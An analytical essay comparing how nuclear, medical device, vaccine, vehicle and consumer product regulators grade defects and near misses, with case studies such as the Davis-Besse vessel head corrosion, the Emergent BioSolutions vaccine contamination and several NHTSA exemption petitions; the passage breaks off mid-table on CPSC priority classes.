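In *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024) reviewed the NRC's oversight of Vogtle and of V.C. Summer, a South Carolina project that its owner cancelled. They concluded that the agency had fulfilled its safety mission and had not delayed construction unnecessarily. None of the nine recommendations in their executive summary is about how to grade a finding; they deal with inspection planning, acceptance criteria, staffing, licensing, communication and cost.

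A backstop is an item on a construction schedule, so an inspector who gives credit for it is relying on a plan that the builder may change. Nist and Lopez-Santiago describe how such changes affected NRC inspectors, who had to watch particular items that the agency had chosen in advance. As the schedule changed, inspectors lost time keeping track of these items and sometimes missed the chance to see the work in the field. The two recommended a more flexible sample of safety-related work, chosen according to risk.

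The NRC released a draft of chapter 2571 for public comment before issuing the final version. In the chapter's revision history, the record of how the staff resolved comments is listed under a heading marked non-public, so readers cannot see which objections the staff accepted.

### How INES rates an event that hurt nobody

A backstop is a check on the builder's schedule, whereas the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is based on the safeguards in the plant itself. Experts brought together by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event was. It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl is at Level 7, Three Mile Island at Level 5, and an event that kills one person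 by radiation at Level 4.

Most events at nuclear plants are failures of equipment or procedures that harm nobody. As the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) points out, a scale based only on actual consequences would rate all of these at Level 0 and so could not be used to tell them apart. INES therefore also covers damage to defence in depth, the practice of putting several safeguards between a fault and an accident. An event that damaged only these safeguards cannot be rated above Level 3, however close it came to causing an accident.

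For a reactor at power, the rating depends on how much of the relevant safety function still works and how often designers expect something to challenge it. An "expected" challenge happens more than once in 100 years, a "possible" one between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and an "unlikely" one less often still. These are the levels when the challenge did not occur:

| State of the safety function | Expected | Possible | Unlikely |
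|---|---|---|---|
| Full, or at the minimum that the operating rules allow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Below that minimum but adequate | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inadequate | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The IAEA illustrates the method with a reactor that has four diesel generators in case it loses outside power. If one generator fails a test while the other three are available, the event is rated Level 0. If staff discover that all four have been out of action for a month, it is probably rated Level 3, even though the outside power never failed. Losing outside power is fairly common, and the plant had no other safeguard to prevent an accident if that happened.

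How long a safeguard was out of action matters much less in INES than in the NRC's scheme for operating reactors, where the rating for a seized pump bearing can rise from Green to Yellow in a year. INES raters consider a lower level only if the outage was very brief, such as a couple of hours for equipment that staff test monthly. In one of the manual's cases, workers left four valves closed after a test, and the reactor ran for 18 days without its containment spray, which helps to confine radioactive material after a large pipe break. Such a break is unlikely, and another system could have served the same purpose, so the event is at Level 1.

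Raters may then add one level if the event reveals inadequate procedures, a poor safety culture, or a common cause that could disable several safeguards. They cannot add more than one level, even if all three are present.

For a reactor in cold shutdown, raters use a more direct count. They work out the worst consequences if every safeguard failed, then count the independent safety layers that remained. A reactor that has never held fuel seems to fall outside the scale, because INES covers events involving radioactive material and radiation sources, so the Vogtle wiring probably had no INES level.

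### Rating a crack as if it had already broken

Some defects make it more likely that a safeguard will be disabled or challenged, without doing either themselves. A crack in a pipe is an example. The IAEA calls such cases potential events, and raters deal with them in two steps. They first rate the event that could have followed as if it had happened, using the safeguards that were available at the time. They then lower the level according to how likely the defect was to lead to that event. The manual gives no formula for this reduction, so raters use their judgement.

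If the potential event is a challenge such as a burst pipe, raters use a second table, because they are assuming that the challenge took place:

| State of the safety function | Expected | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| At the minimum that the operating rules allow | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Adequate | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Inadequate | 3 or an accident level | 3 or an accident level | 3 or an accident level |

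In another of the manual's cases, a heavy-water reactor being refuelled at full power leaked 22 tonnes of coolant, about a tenth of the total, before staff controlled the leak. If they had not, it would have become a small loss-of-coolant accident, which is a "possible" challenge. All the safeguards for such an accident were available, so the potential event is at Level 1. The operators were unlikely to fail to control the leak, which lowers the rating to Level 0. But the cause was a faulty interlock that routine checks did not cover, and plant staff already knew about this gap, so the final rating is Level 1.

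For cracks and other structural defects, the rating depends first on whether the inspection programme found the defect before it grew too large, as intended. A defect still within the acceptable size is rated Level 0, much as a builder's own discovery is minor under chapter 2571. If the defect is larger than the programme allows for, raters assume that the component failed and apply the two steps. They must also consider the whole time the defect probably existed, including earlier months of operation, even if workers found it while the reactor was shut down.

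### Davis-Besse

On 16 February 2002, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio shut down for refuelling and an inspection of the nozzles through which the control rod drives enter the vessel head, the steel lid on top of the reactor. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, workers found cracks in several nozzles and began to repair them. When they removed a machine from nozzle 3 on 6 March, the nozzle tipped against its neighbour, which could not have happened if sound steel had been holding it in place.

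After clearing away deposits of boric acid, the workers found a cavity about five inches long and four to five inches wide. Reactor coolant, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the cracks and corroded the steel. The cavity went through all 6.63 inches of the head's carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the coolant. The lining had withstood the full pressure of the operating reactor, although nobody had designed it to. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the cavity was discovered "by chance".

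The NRC graded the failure to prevent this damage Red, its highest grade. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding* (2003) concluded that the cavity had raised the core damage frequency by more than 1E-4 a year. A crack around another nozzle would have been graded Yellow or Red by itself. The owner, FirstEnergy, did not contest the Red grade but questioned one of the assumptions about how fast the steel corroded.

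FirstEnergy's investigators thought that the cavity had grown by an average of two inches a year over the previous four years. The NRC used seven inches a year as an upper bound because two laboratory experiments under similar conditions had produced that rate. Over another two-year operating cycle, the cavity would have grown by 4 inches at the lower rate and 14 at the higher one. The NRC staff ran their analysis with upper and lower bounds because nobody knew enough about the corrosion to choose a most likely value. FirstEnergy objected that seven inches a year could not have lasted long, but the NRC knew of no basis for this claim.

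The NRC's letter gives no INES level, but a rater can estimate one from the IAEA's 2009 manual. The estimate is not an official rating, because a 2001 edition was in force when workers found the cavity. The cavity was far larger than any defect the inspections should have allowed, and the reactor had been running with it. The rater must therefore treat the case as if the lining had broken and the reactor had lost coolant.

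If the emergency cooling was fully available, a small break gives Level 1 and a large one Level 2. The rater may subtract a level because the lining held, but would add one for safety culture, since the NRC traced the corrosion to weaknesses in it. The result is Level 1 or 2. It cannot be raised to Level 3, because the IAEA reserves that increase for cases where one more event would have caused an accident. If the emergency cooling would have failed, a break in the lining would have been enough to cause an accident, and Level 3 is appropriate.

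Public Citizen, an advocacy group, pointed to a preliminary Yellow finding from July 2003 that the emergency cooling systems had serious defects and might not have worked properly. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (March 2004) added that FirstEnergy had not correctly designed the high-pressure injection pumps for one mode of emergency cooling. These defects make Level 3 look like the better rating, although none of the documents establishes that the cooling would have failed completely.

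Red is the highest rating on the NRC's scale, while Level 3 on INES has four levels above it. The ratings differ mostly because the scales have different purposes. INES has to leave room for accidents that release radioactive material, so a near miss can never rank as high as Three Mile Island. The NRC's colours show how much the risk increased, and a large enough increase is Red whether or not an accident happened. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue for the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

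### Checks that fail together

Chapter 2571 does not require a backstop to be independent of the check that missed the defect. This matters because the defects that most need a backstop have already got past an earlier check. Suppose two inspections each miss one defect in ten. If their misses are unrelated, the second has a 90% chance of catching a defect that the first missed. If both inspectors use the same checklist and miss only defects in places it leaves out, the second has no chance of catching what the first missed.

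Davis-Besse relied on leak detection as a backstop, though nobody called it that. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the industry considered in 1993 whether leaking nozzles could extensively corrode a vessel head. It concluded that this was unlikely because somebody would detect the leak first, and the NRC agreed.

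Staff had several chances to detect it. Boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors, built up on the fins of air coolers, and lay in large deposits on the vessel head. These signs appeared in separate places, but each was useful only if staff traced the acid to its source. The plant's limit on leakage from the reactor did not help either, because the leak was only about 0.2 gallons a minute near the end, a fifth of the limit.

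The schedule also failed as a safeguard. In August 2001, the NRC asked plants about their inspections for nozzle cracks. Davis-Besse's staff asked to put off their inspection until the refuelling outage in early 2002, and the NRC agreed. FirstEnergy later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC while arguing that the plant was safe to keep running. The NRC also found that the plant had often deferred inspections, maintenance and modifications that could have prevented the damage or revealed it sooner. An inspection can meet the second condition for a backstop when an assessor grades the finding and still take place much later than planned.

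Other schemes take dependence between safeguards into account. INES raters count only independent layers for a reactor in cold shutdown, and they can raise the level when one cause threatens several safeguards. Under the software guidance in MIL-STD-882E, too, only independent safeguards count. Under chapter 2571, staff consider common causes and missed opportunities only when the table cannot give a reasonable answer and they have to use judgement instead. If a backstop makes the finding Green in the table, that rating is final, and staff do not have to consider why the earlier checks failed.

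Requiring full independence may be impractical. The last inspections on a building site usually involve the same company, drawings and quality programme as the earlier ones, so a strict rule would leave few backstops to credit. Full independence may also be unnecessary if inspectors apply the third condition carefully, because a check that shares the earlier one's blind spot cannot detect the defect with reasonable certainty.

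But graders can easily read "able to detect" as describing the procedure on paper. It would be better to credit a later check only if whatever made the earlier one fail would not affect it too. A test that operates a valve can catch what a visual inspection missed, even when the same company does both, because a valve that opens at the wrong time is hard to overlook. A second visual inspection deserves much less credit if it will use the same bad checklist as the first.

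This would weaken the case for the Green grade for Vogtle's raceways. A final walkdown should earn little credit when the department doing it had already approved faulty work and kept the same habits. The required inspection of cable separation should earn more, but only if the inspectors measured the gaps themselves instead of relying on the earlier approvals.

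## Medical devices and vaccines: a higher grade once the product is released

Auditors of medical device makers raise the grade by one if a faulty device has left the company's control. They do not try to predict what later checks would have caught, whereas the NRC's chapter 2571 gives builders credit for checks that have not happened yet.

The rule comes from GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012). GHTF, the Global Harmonization Task Force, was a voluntary group of device regulators and companies that wanted regulators in different countries to be able to compare audit results. It thought the usual labels, "major" and "minor", gave too little detail, so its system uses a scale from 1 to 5.

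An auditor uses the scale to grade a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement of ISO 13485. This international standard covers the procedures, records and controls a company uses to design and make its devices. The grade therefore applies to a fault in how the company works, such as poor control of a supplier, and not to any faulty device that may result.

### How auditors reach a grade

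The first step depends on which clause of the standard the company broke and whether it had broken it before. Clauses 4.1 to 6.3 cover matters such as document control, management reviews and training. GHTF regards their effect on safety and performance as indirect, so a fault there starts at 1. Clauses 6.4 to 8.5 cover design, purchasing, production and corrective action. Their effect is direct, so a fault there starts at 3. The auditor adds a point if either of the last two audits that examined the same sub-clause also found a fault.

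In the second step, the auditor adds one point if the company has no documented procedure for the requirement and another if the fault led to the release of a nonconforming device.

| Fault | Grade after first step | Procedure absent | Device released | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect, first time | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Indirect, repeat | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct, first time | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
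| Direct, repeat | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last cell adds up to 6, but GHTF capped the scale at 5 because a 5 already means that somebody has to intervene.

The starting grade depends largely on which clause the company breached. Suppose a company's own procedure requires it to revalidate its injection moulding process every year, and it skips a year when the process had not changed. The standard does not require annual revalidation and safety does not seem to be at stake, so GHTF treats this as a failure to follow paperwork and starts it at 1. Skipping the quarterly dose audits that show a company's radiation treatment still sterilises the product starts at 3.

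Beyond this, the scale barely accounts for severity. A fault that could kill a patient and one that could cause a mild rash both start at 3 if they come under the same clause. The scale also does not measure exposure, since it adds the same point whether one device was released or 100,000.

### The same fault in the factory and after shipment

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) uses these grades. One MDSAP audit of a factory serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. A company can use the audit report to support a device licence in Canada or a registration in Brazil, according to MDSAP.

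Suppose a supplier changes the plastic in a valve for an infusion pump, a machine that feeds drugs into a patient's vein. The pump maker does not notice, because it has not been checking the supplier properly. The new plastic can crack and let the drug run in too fast. An auditor finds the problem while every affected pump is still in the maker's warehouse. Supplier control is in clause 7.4, so this is a direct fault, and its grade is 3. If the maker had already shipped some of the pumps to hospitals, the grade would be 4.

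If auditors had already found a fault in the maker's supplier control at the previous audit, the two grades would be 4 and 5. GHTF gives two similar examples, both repeat findings. A company that switched suppliers without approval, with no evidence that a bad product had reached the market, gets a 4. A company that shipped a nonconforming product after a supplier changed a specification gets a 5.

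MDSAP's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022) lays down what happens next:

| Grade | What regulators receive | Full report due |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The company's plan for fixing the fault | Within 90 days |
| 4 | The plan, with evidence that the company is carrying it out | Within 90 days, or 45 if there are more than two grade 4s |
| 5 | An alert within five working days, then the plan and evidence | Within 45 days |

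More than two grade 4 findings also trigger the five-day alert. The company has 15 days to submit its plan and 30 days from the end of the audit to supply evidence, according to the auditing firm SAI Assurance.

Whether a device has been released thus matters at two points on the scale. Moving from 3 to 4 means regulators see evidence of the repair, and moving from 4 to 5 means they hear about the fault within a week. The effect also builds up over an audit, since three first-time faults that led to the release of defective devices produce three grade 4s and an alert. If the devices are caught in the warehouse, any number of similar faults produces only grade 3s and no alert.

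Auditors must also send an alert, whatever the grades, if they perceive a threat to public health or detect fraud or counterfeit products. An auditor who thought the valve could kill people might send an alert while the pumps were still in the warehouse, though it would be harder to call them a threat to public health there.

The grade makes less difference to the company's certificate. MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) compares the release of a faulty device to a "major" nonconformity, so auditors must accept and verify the repair before they decide on certification. But the same generally applies to any fault that could affect safety, so the pump maker would have to satisfy its auditors whether or not it had released the pump.

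### What the 2021 guideline changed and what it left alone

The guideline took effect on 8 September 2021. In more recent training slides, *Overview Of The MDSAP Audit Process*, Lewandowski-Walker still tells auditors to grade each nonconformity. The slides link to a February 2026 edition of the program's audit manual and list the grading form, but not the guideline, among their references.

In 2012 a missing document was enough to incur the point for an absent procedure. MDSAP now also requires that the company failed to do what the document should have described, because a company can do a job properly without documenting it and can also document it and still do it badly. MDSAP also reclassified the clause on the file that describes a device as having a direct effect on safety, and the clause on internal audits as having an indirect one.

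It also softened the rule on repeats. Auditors should not normally raise a fault again while the company is making repairs they have accepted, unless they can show that the repairs are not working. The NRC took a similar view of the repeated cable faults at Vogtle.

Only a successful appeal can change the grade, so the 4 would stay on record even if the pump maker replaced every valve the day after the audit. The initial risk in MIL-STD-882E likewise keeps its value after the designers have removed the hazard.

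MDSAP's *Guidelines on the Nonconformity Grading and Exchange Form* (2021) has a different procedure for faults that the company can show it had recorded before the audit and was dealing with properly. The auditor still works out the full grade but puts it in brackets, marks the fault for monitoring and leaves it out of the count. This is better than the NRC's approach to self-identified defects, which inspectors usually do not document at all, because it gives the company credit while still letting anyone reviewing several years of forms see a trend.

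### When has a device been released?

Under the guideline, releasing a nonconforming product puts it on the market and outside the control of the manufacturer's quality system. This is clear enough for the pumps, but less clear when nobody knows whether the devices are faulty.

Winter (2018), in *Workshop*, a set of slides for a meeting of regulators, auditors and manufacturers, reported that auditors disagreed about when to add this point. Some added it only when they could demonstrate that a nonconforming device had gone out, and others added it when they merely suspected one had. Winter also described a harder problem, in which nobody can establish afterwards whether the devices conform. For example, a company validates its process for sterilising implants because testing an implant ruins it. If the company shipped implants without that validation, they may still all be sterile.

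GHTF's examples use different standards of proof for adding the extra point. In one, a company that had no evidence of validating a design, and had shipped the product to five customers, gets the point, although nothing in the example shows that the product was unsafe. In another, the auditor adds no point because it is "unlikely" that the fault put a nonconforming product on the market, and in a third because there is no evidence that it did. The 2021 guideline repeats the 2012 explanation almost word for word and does not specify which standard applies.

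Releasing a nonconforming device does not raise the grade if the company releases it "under concession", which requires an adequate technical and scientific justification. The device then no longer counts as nonconforming, even though it does not meet the original specification and patients are using it.

### Recalls and stock recoveries

In the United States, release also decides whether a product's removal is a recall. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, vaccines and medical devices, uses three terms for the removal or correction of a product. eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the agency's regulations, defines them as follows:

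- A recall concerns a marketed product that breaks the law seriously enough for the FDA to take legal action, for example by seizing it.
- A market withdrawal concerns a distributed product with a minor violation, or none.
- A stock recovery concerns a product that the firm has not marketed or that has not left its direct control.

For a stock recovery, the product must be on premises that the firm owns or controls, and the firm must not have released any of the lot for sale or use. So if the pump maker has released just 50 pumps from a lot of 2,000, it cannot treat the 1,950 it still holds as a stock recovery.

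Once the FDA has decided that an action is a recall, it assigns one of three classes.

| Class | What use of the product could do |
|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death |
| II | Temporary or medically reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Not likely to harm health |

The class depends on a health hazard evaluation. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, an ad hoc committee of FDA scientists carries it out and considers, among other things, whether the product has already caused disease or injury, whether existing conditions could make the problem worse, and which groups of people are most at risk. The rule's last three factors, in FindLaw's text, are the hazard's seriousness, its likelihood, and its immediate and long-term consequences.

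The classes combine severity and likelihood, as MIL-STD-882E's matrix does. A defect that could kill is Class I if death is reasonably probable and Class II if the chance of death is remote. Likelihood here means the chance of harm to an individual user, so a recall of 50 pumps can be Class I while a recall of a million mislabelled boxes can be Class III. The committee may consider factors outside the list, but none of the three definitions includes the number of units distributed. That number matters more for the recall strategy, which covers how far down the supply chain the firm must go, whether the public needs a warning, and how thoroughly to check that customers got the message.

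The FDA does not assign a class to a stock recovery, because it uses recall classes to tell people what to do about products that are already out. If the pumps stay in the warehouse, the valve that could kill a patient gets no class, while a harmless misprint on a shipped box may become a Class III recall. This does not mean the FDA has judged the misprint to be worse.

### Which reports fall away

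Under part 806 of the same regulations, a device maker must report a correction or removal to the FDA within ten working days if it acted to reduce a risk to health. Stock recoveries, which involve only devices that have not left the maker's direct control, are exempt. Similarly, manufacturers of licensed vaccines must report a production deviation only if it involves product they have distributed.

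The July 2021 edition of FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* says staff do not normally enter stock recoveries in the agency's recall database. The FDA uses that database for its weekly Enforcement Report, in which it publishes recalls. The manual for FDA investigators also says that stock recoveries are not recalls.

A company that catches a dangerous fault in its own warehouse may therefore not have to report it to the FDA or explain it publicly. The company must still keep records, which an inspector can read on the next visit. But other manufacturers who buy the same plastic from the same supplier won't learn about the valve from the Enforcement Report.

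### Emergent BioSolutions

In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson discovered that a batch of its Covid-19 vaccine contained the virus used to make AstraZeneca's. Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, had produced the batch at its Bayview plant in Baltimore, where it made the active ingredient for both vaccines under an arrangement with the US government. The New York Times reported that the mix-up had ruined up to 15 million doses.

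Johnson & Johnson's quality testing caught the contamination before anyone had filled vials from the batch. Emergent's chief executive acknowledged at a congressional hearing in May that a Johnson & Johnson laboratory had found it. The batch still had other checks to pass, and the FDA had not authorised the plant to supply the vaccine. No Covid-19 vaccine made there had gone to people in the United States, but AstraZeneca doses from the plant had gone to Canada and Mexico. The Canadian regulator reviewed test results before confirming that it considered Canada's doses safe.

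On 3 April the US government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of vaccine production at the plant and told AstraZeneca to move its work elsewhere. FDA inspectors arrived on 12 April. Four days later, Emergent agreed to the agency's request to stop making new material and quarantine what it had.

The inspectors finished on 20 April and listed nine observations. They criticised Emergent for failing to investigate the contamination thoroughly, and they found no assurance that other batches were free of it. Workers had moved between the areas for the two vaccines without records that they had showered and changed as required. The inspectors also criticised the cleaning, training, waste handling and building design.

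By the time of the hearing, enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for more than 100 million doses was waiting for FDA review. In June the agency allowed the use of two batches and ruled several others unsuitable. It let the plant resume production with extra controls at the end of July. The government ended its contract with Emergent in November.

In May 2022, staff of the House Oversight committee and the subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis reported that a total of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had been destroyed because of poor quality control. They also found that Emergent had received repeated warnings about the plant before the mix-up. According to the report, Emergent employees had removed the tags that marked batches as on hold before an FDA visit in February 2021, to keep inspectors from noticing them.

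### The batch or the factory

If the FDA had been grading only the batch, it would have had little left to do after March. A routine check had found the contamination, nobody had received a dose, and the batch was going to be destroyed. There was no recall, so there was no recall class. The NRC's rule on backstops would also have supported a low grade, because a scheduled test could detect the fault and did.

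The agency's actions make sense only as a judgement on the factory. It halted production and reviewed other batches because the same staff had made them in the same building, and because the inspectors did not trust Emergent's explanation of what had gone wrong. Testing one batch for contamination also provides evidence about the batches next to it, some of which may have faults that nobody has tested for.

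The hold tags matter for the same reason. They affected how far the FDA could rely on what the plant's staff showed its inspectors, even though they changed nothing about the vaccine in the containers. An inspector who cannot rely on what the staff show has to doubt the good results as well as the bad ones.

GHTF's scale is for medical devices and nobody used it to grade the mix-up, but it can be applied as an exercise. Emergent's failure to keep the two vaccines apart would come under a clause on contamination control, which has a direct effect, so it would start at 3. The New York Times reported that Emergent had already thrown away five lots of AstraZeneca vaccine between October 2020 and January 2021 because of contamination or suspected contamination. If earlier audits had cited the same sub-clause, the grade would be 4. It would not rise to 5, because no contaminated vaccine had been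 released. A single 4 does not trigger an alert, so regulators could have waited 90 days for the full report unless the auditors saw a public health threat or found other serious faults.

The scale would treat Johnson & Johnson differently. GHTF defines the manufacturer as whoever is responsible for a product sold under their name, even if another company makes it, so Johnson & Johnson would be the manufacturer and Emergent its supplier. An auditor could fault Johnson & Johnson for choosing or supervising Emergent badly, but Johnson & Johnson's own test did stop the batch. A single grade for the batch could not record both that Emergent's controls failed and that at least one of Johnson & Johnson's worked.

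### Reasons for the release point

GHTF gives two reasons for adding a point when a faulty device is released. The release is "direct evidence of a QMS failure" (QMS stands for quality management system), and the manufacturer can no longer control the device once it is on the market.

The second reason is present danger. While the pumps are in the warehouse, the maker can keep them there. After shipment, it has to find them, and some may already be in use. This is a good reason to alert regulators quickly, as a grade of 5 does, but a weaker reason to keep that grade on the record after the maker has recovered every pump.

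The first reason for the higher grade is that the release of a bad lot is evidence about the factory, not just bad luck. Every factory makes some bad parts, and the quality system exists partly to keep them from being released. When a bad lot gets out, the final inspection has failed, in addition to whatever caused the fault. Suppose an auditor thinks a factory's final inspection is equally likely to be good, catching nine bad lots in ten, or poor, catching five in ten. The chance that it is poor rises from 50% to 83% if a bad lot gets out, and falls to 36% if the inspection stops the lot.

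But luck still plays a large part in the grade. Suppose two pump makers have the same careless supplier control and the same final inspection, which passes both their lots. One ships its lot on Monday, and the auditor arrives on Tuesday. The other's lorry breaks down, so its lot is still in the warehouse when the auditor finds the valves. The first maker gets a 4 and the second a 3, even though the auditor has the same evidence about how well each factory works.

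The scale gives the same grade to a bad lot stopped by the factory's own check, one an auditor found before that check, and one that passed every check but had not yet shipped. On the figures above, the chance that the inspection is poor would be 36% in the first case, 50% in the second and 83% in the third. Auditors could, with little downside, ask who stopped the lot and whether it had already passed final inspection. A maker whose bad lot had passed its last check could then get the extra point for a failed system even if the lot was still in the warehouse, and the five-day alert could depend separately on whether devices were in use.

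Oddly, the cap of 5 exempts only the companies with the worst controls from the extra point for release. A company that repeats a direct fault and has no procedure for preventing it is already at 5, so releasing the device does not raise its grade.

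## Cars, consumer products and aircraft: risk to one person or to everyone exposed

The FDA defines its recall classes by the danger to an individual user. Some other regulators also consider how many people are exposed, which can reverse which of two defects ranks as more severe.

Suppose a company makes two models of kettle with faulty insulation. It has sold 100 of model A, each with a 1 in 500 chance of electrocuting its owner over the kettle's life, and 10 million of model B, each with a 1 in 2 million chance.

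individual risk = chance that one exposed person comes to harm

population risk = individual risk × number of people exposed

The individual risk is 1 in 500 for an owner of model A, 4,000 times the 1 in 2 million risk for an owner of model B. But model B is expected to kill five people, 25 times as many as the 0.2 expected for model A. If the company had found both faults before selling any kettles, both population risks would be zero, but anyone who later used an unrepaired kettle would still face the same individual risk.

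### When a car maker asks to skip a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for road vehicles and their parts in the United States. A company that finds its products break a standard must normally notify the owners and fix the fault for free. The procedure that begins with *49 CFR 556.2* in the Code of Federal Regulations lets the company petition for an exemption on the grounds that the breach is inconsequential to safety. NHTSA takes public comments and then grants or denies the petition, so this scale has only two grades.

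In *Continental Tire the Americas, LLC, Denial of Petition* (2023), NHTSA refused to grant an exemption even though so few faulty tyres had been sold that hardly anyone could be hurt. Because of a mould error, some car tyres that Continental made in March 2020 lacked most of their identification number. One sidewall should have read "DOT 036 0F934V 1020" but had only "DOT 1020", and the other had only "DOT". Continental quarantined its remaining stock, which left about three of the tyres on the market. It knew of no accidents or complaints.

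NHTSA denied the petition. Buyers use the number to register their tyres so that the manufacturer can warn them about a recall, and owners of these three tyres could not register them. A missing number is dangerous only if the tyre also has another defect, and NHTSA considered what would happen to the driver in that case.

NHTSA does not accept that a breach is inconsequential because few items are affected, or because only a small percentage of them are likely to show the fault. It looks at the "consequence to an occupant who is exposed". As in the kettle example, this means considering the risk to one person without multiplying it by the number of people exposed. NHTSA goes further by assuming that the person has already encountered the fault, much as the NRC's older scheme assumed that the reactor was already running with the defect.

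The number of tyres also made no difference in NHTSA's *PT. Multistrada Arah Sarana Tbk, Denial of Petition* (2025), which involved about 1,673,307 tyres, over half a million times as many as Continental's. Their identification numbers were too long. The manufacturer claimed that owners could still register the tyres on its website, but when NHTSA tried, the site accepted no more than 13 characters and the tyres' numbers had 14. The agency saw no problem with the tyres' performance but denied the petition because owners who could not register might never hear about a recall.

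There are good reasons to ignore how many products are affected. The owner of one of Continental's three tyres is in the same danger as the owner of one of Multistrada's, and has as good a claim to be warned. If small numbers were an excuse, makers of rare sports cars could also ignore standards that large companies have to meet. NHTSA cites its earlier refusal to excuse Morgan, whose three-wheeled car sold in very low numbers and was unlikely to be driven much. However, finding three tyres may be expensive. They are also hard to trace without the numbers missing from them, so the recall may be hampered by the same problem that justified it.

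### A grant for four motorcycles

NHTSA (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for about 20 SOLO motorcycles from ElectraMeccanica. The wheel rims lacked their manufacturer's name or trademark. Four of the motorcycles had gone to customers, and ElectraMeccanica had corrected or was correcting the rest in the United States.

NHTSA repeated in its decision that small numbers do not justify an exemption, so ElectraMeccanica needed other grounds. The company pointed out that it had only one supplier for that style of rim and that the rims carried all the other required markings, including the date of manufacture. NHTSA agreed that an owner with a damaged rim could contact the vehicle's maker or use the size marked on the rim to buy a replacement.

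Both cases involved a handful of products with missing identification. The motorcycle owners could still get help without the missing mark, but the tyre owners could not register for a warning. This difference in what happens to one exposed person fits the agency's stated test.

The exemption, though, applied only to motorcycles that ElectraMeccanica no longer controlled when it determined that they broke the standard. Once the company had told dealers about the rims, they could not sell any motorcycles they still had, even though NHTSA excused the same missing name on those already sold to customers.

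This is the reverse of the rule for medical devices, where release raises the grade. The law lets NHTSA waive only the duties to notify owners and provide a remedy, and an unsold motorcycle has no owner to notify. The difference doesn't mean that NHTSA considers the unsold motorcycle more dangerous. The result also makes practical sense, because a company can usually mark a rim in its own warehouse more cheaply than it can trace a buyer.

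### Who the exposed person is

A grade based on one exposed person depends a lot on the circumstances the grader imagines for them. NHTSA (2026) considered about 19,917 Teslas whose dipped headlamps sent too much light upwards and to the side. The limit in that zone is 125 candela, and the brightest lamp in a sample of 25 pairs reached 230.1. Tesla argued that the stray light fell outside everyone's line of sight. It also drove two cars on a proving ground and measured no excessive glare for oncoming drivers.

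NHTSA replied that the limit also protects drivers in rain, snow and fog, when stray light can reduce contrast and hide what is ahead. Tesla had tested one scenario, on a dry road under a clear sky. The agency therefore considered the risk to someone driving near one of these cars in bad weather, and it did not estimate how often that happens.

The same reasoning appears in NHTSA's *Daimler Coaches North America, LLC, Denial of Petition* (2026), which concerned about 538 buses in which the symbol on the hazard-light switch did not light up. Daimler argued that the switch was large, red and at eye level, and that trained drivers would know where to find it. NHTSA imagined an emergency on a pitch-black rural road and calculated that a bus at highway speed could travel more than 150 feet without its warning lights while the driver spent two seconds looking for the switch. It called the burden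 on a company in such a case "substantial and difficult to meet".

A company cannot easily get a defect treated as inconsequential by showing that only some of its products fail. In tests for the retailer Harbor Freight, two of six trailer lights of one type and three of eleven of another failed to meet the brightness requirements. The retailer called these isolated random failures. According to NHTSA's *Harbor Freight Tools, Denial of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2026), the same data suggested that the lights did not consistently meet the standard. The worst light was 38.1% over its limit. Southern Nuclear's similar argument about the raceways at Vogtle had also failed.

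An absence of complaints is weak evidence that a product already on the road is safe. NHTSA pointed out that a driver dazzled at night by a passing trailer's lights has little chance of identifying their brand. If nobody has used the product yet, the absence of complaints is no evidence of safety, because nobody has had a reason to complain.

A company's petition can succeed if the fault would make no difference even in bad conditions. Volkswagen petitioned NHTSA over a placard that gave a tyre pressure for the spare in cars that had no spare. NHTSA granted the petition because there was no spare tyre to underinflate or overload.

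### Consumer products: the number distributed is a factor

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers household goods, toys and sports equipment in the United States, about 15,000 types of product according to CPSC's *Recall Handbook*. It can require a company to act on a "substantial product hazard". Under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, a defect qualifies if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public because of any of the following:

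- the pattern of the defect
- the number of defective products distributed in commerce
- the severity of the risk
- some other reason

The law joins these factors with "or", so a defect doesn't need to rate high on all of them. Model A could qualify because its risk to each owner is severe, and model B because there are 10 million of them. Under the Commission's guidance in section 1115.12 of its rules, even one defective product can be a substantial hazard if the possible injury is serious or likely. A few defective products ordinarily don't qualify if the possible injury is minor and unlikely. The number distributed therefore matters most for defects between these extremes, where it can turn a small risk to each owner into a substantial risk to the public.

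The Commission's staff make a preliminary decision on whether the hazard is substantial. They then rank it in a three-tier priority system, according to JD Supra's *The Road to Recall*.

| Class | Death or grievous injury | Serious injury | Moderate injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Likely or very likely | Very likely | |
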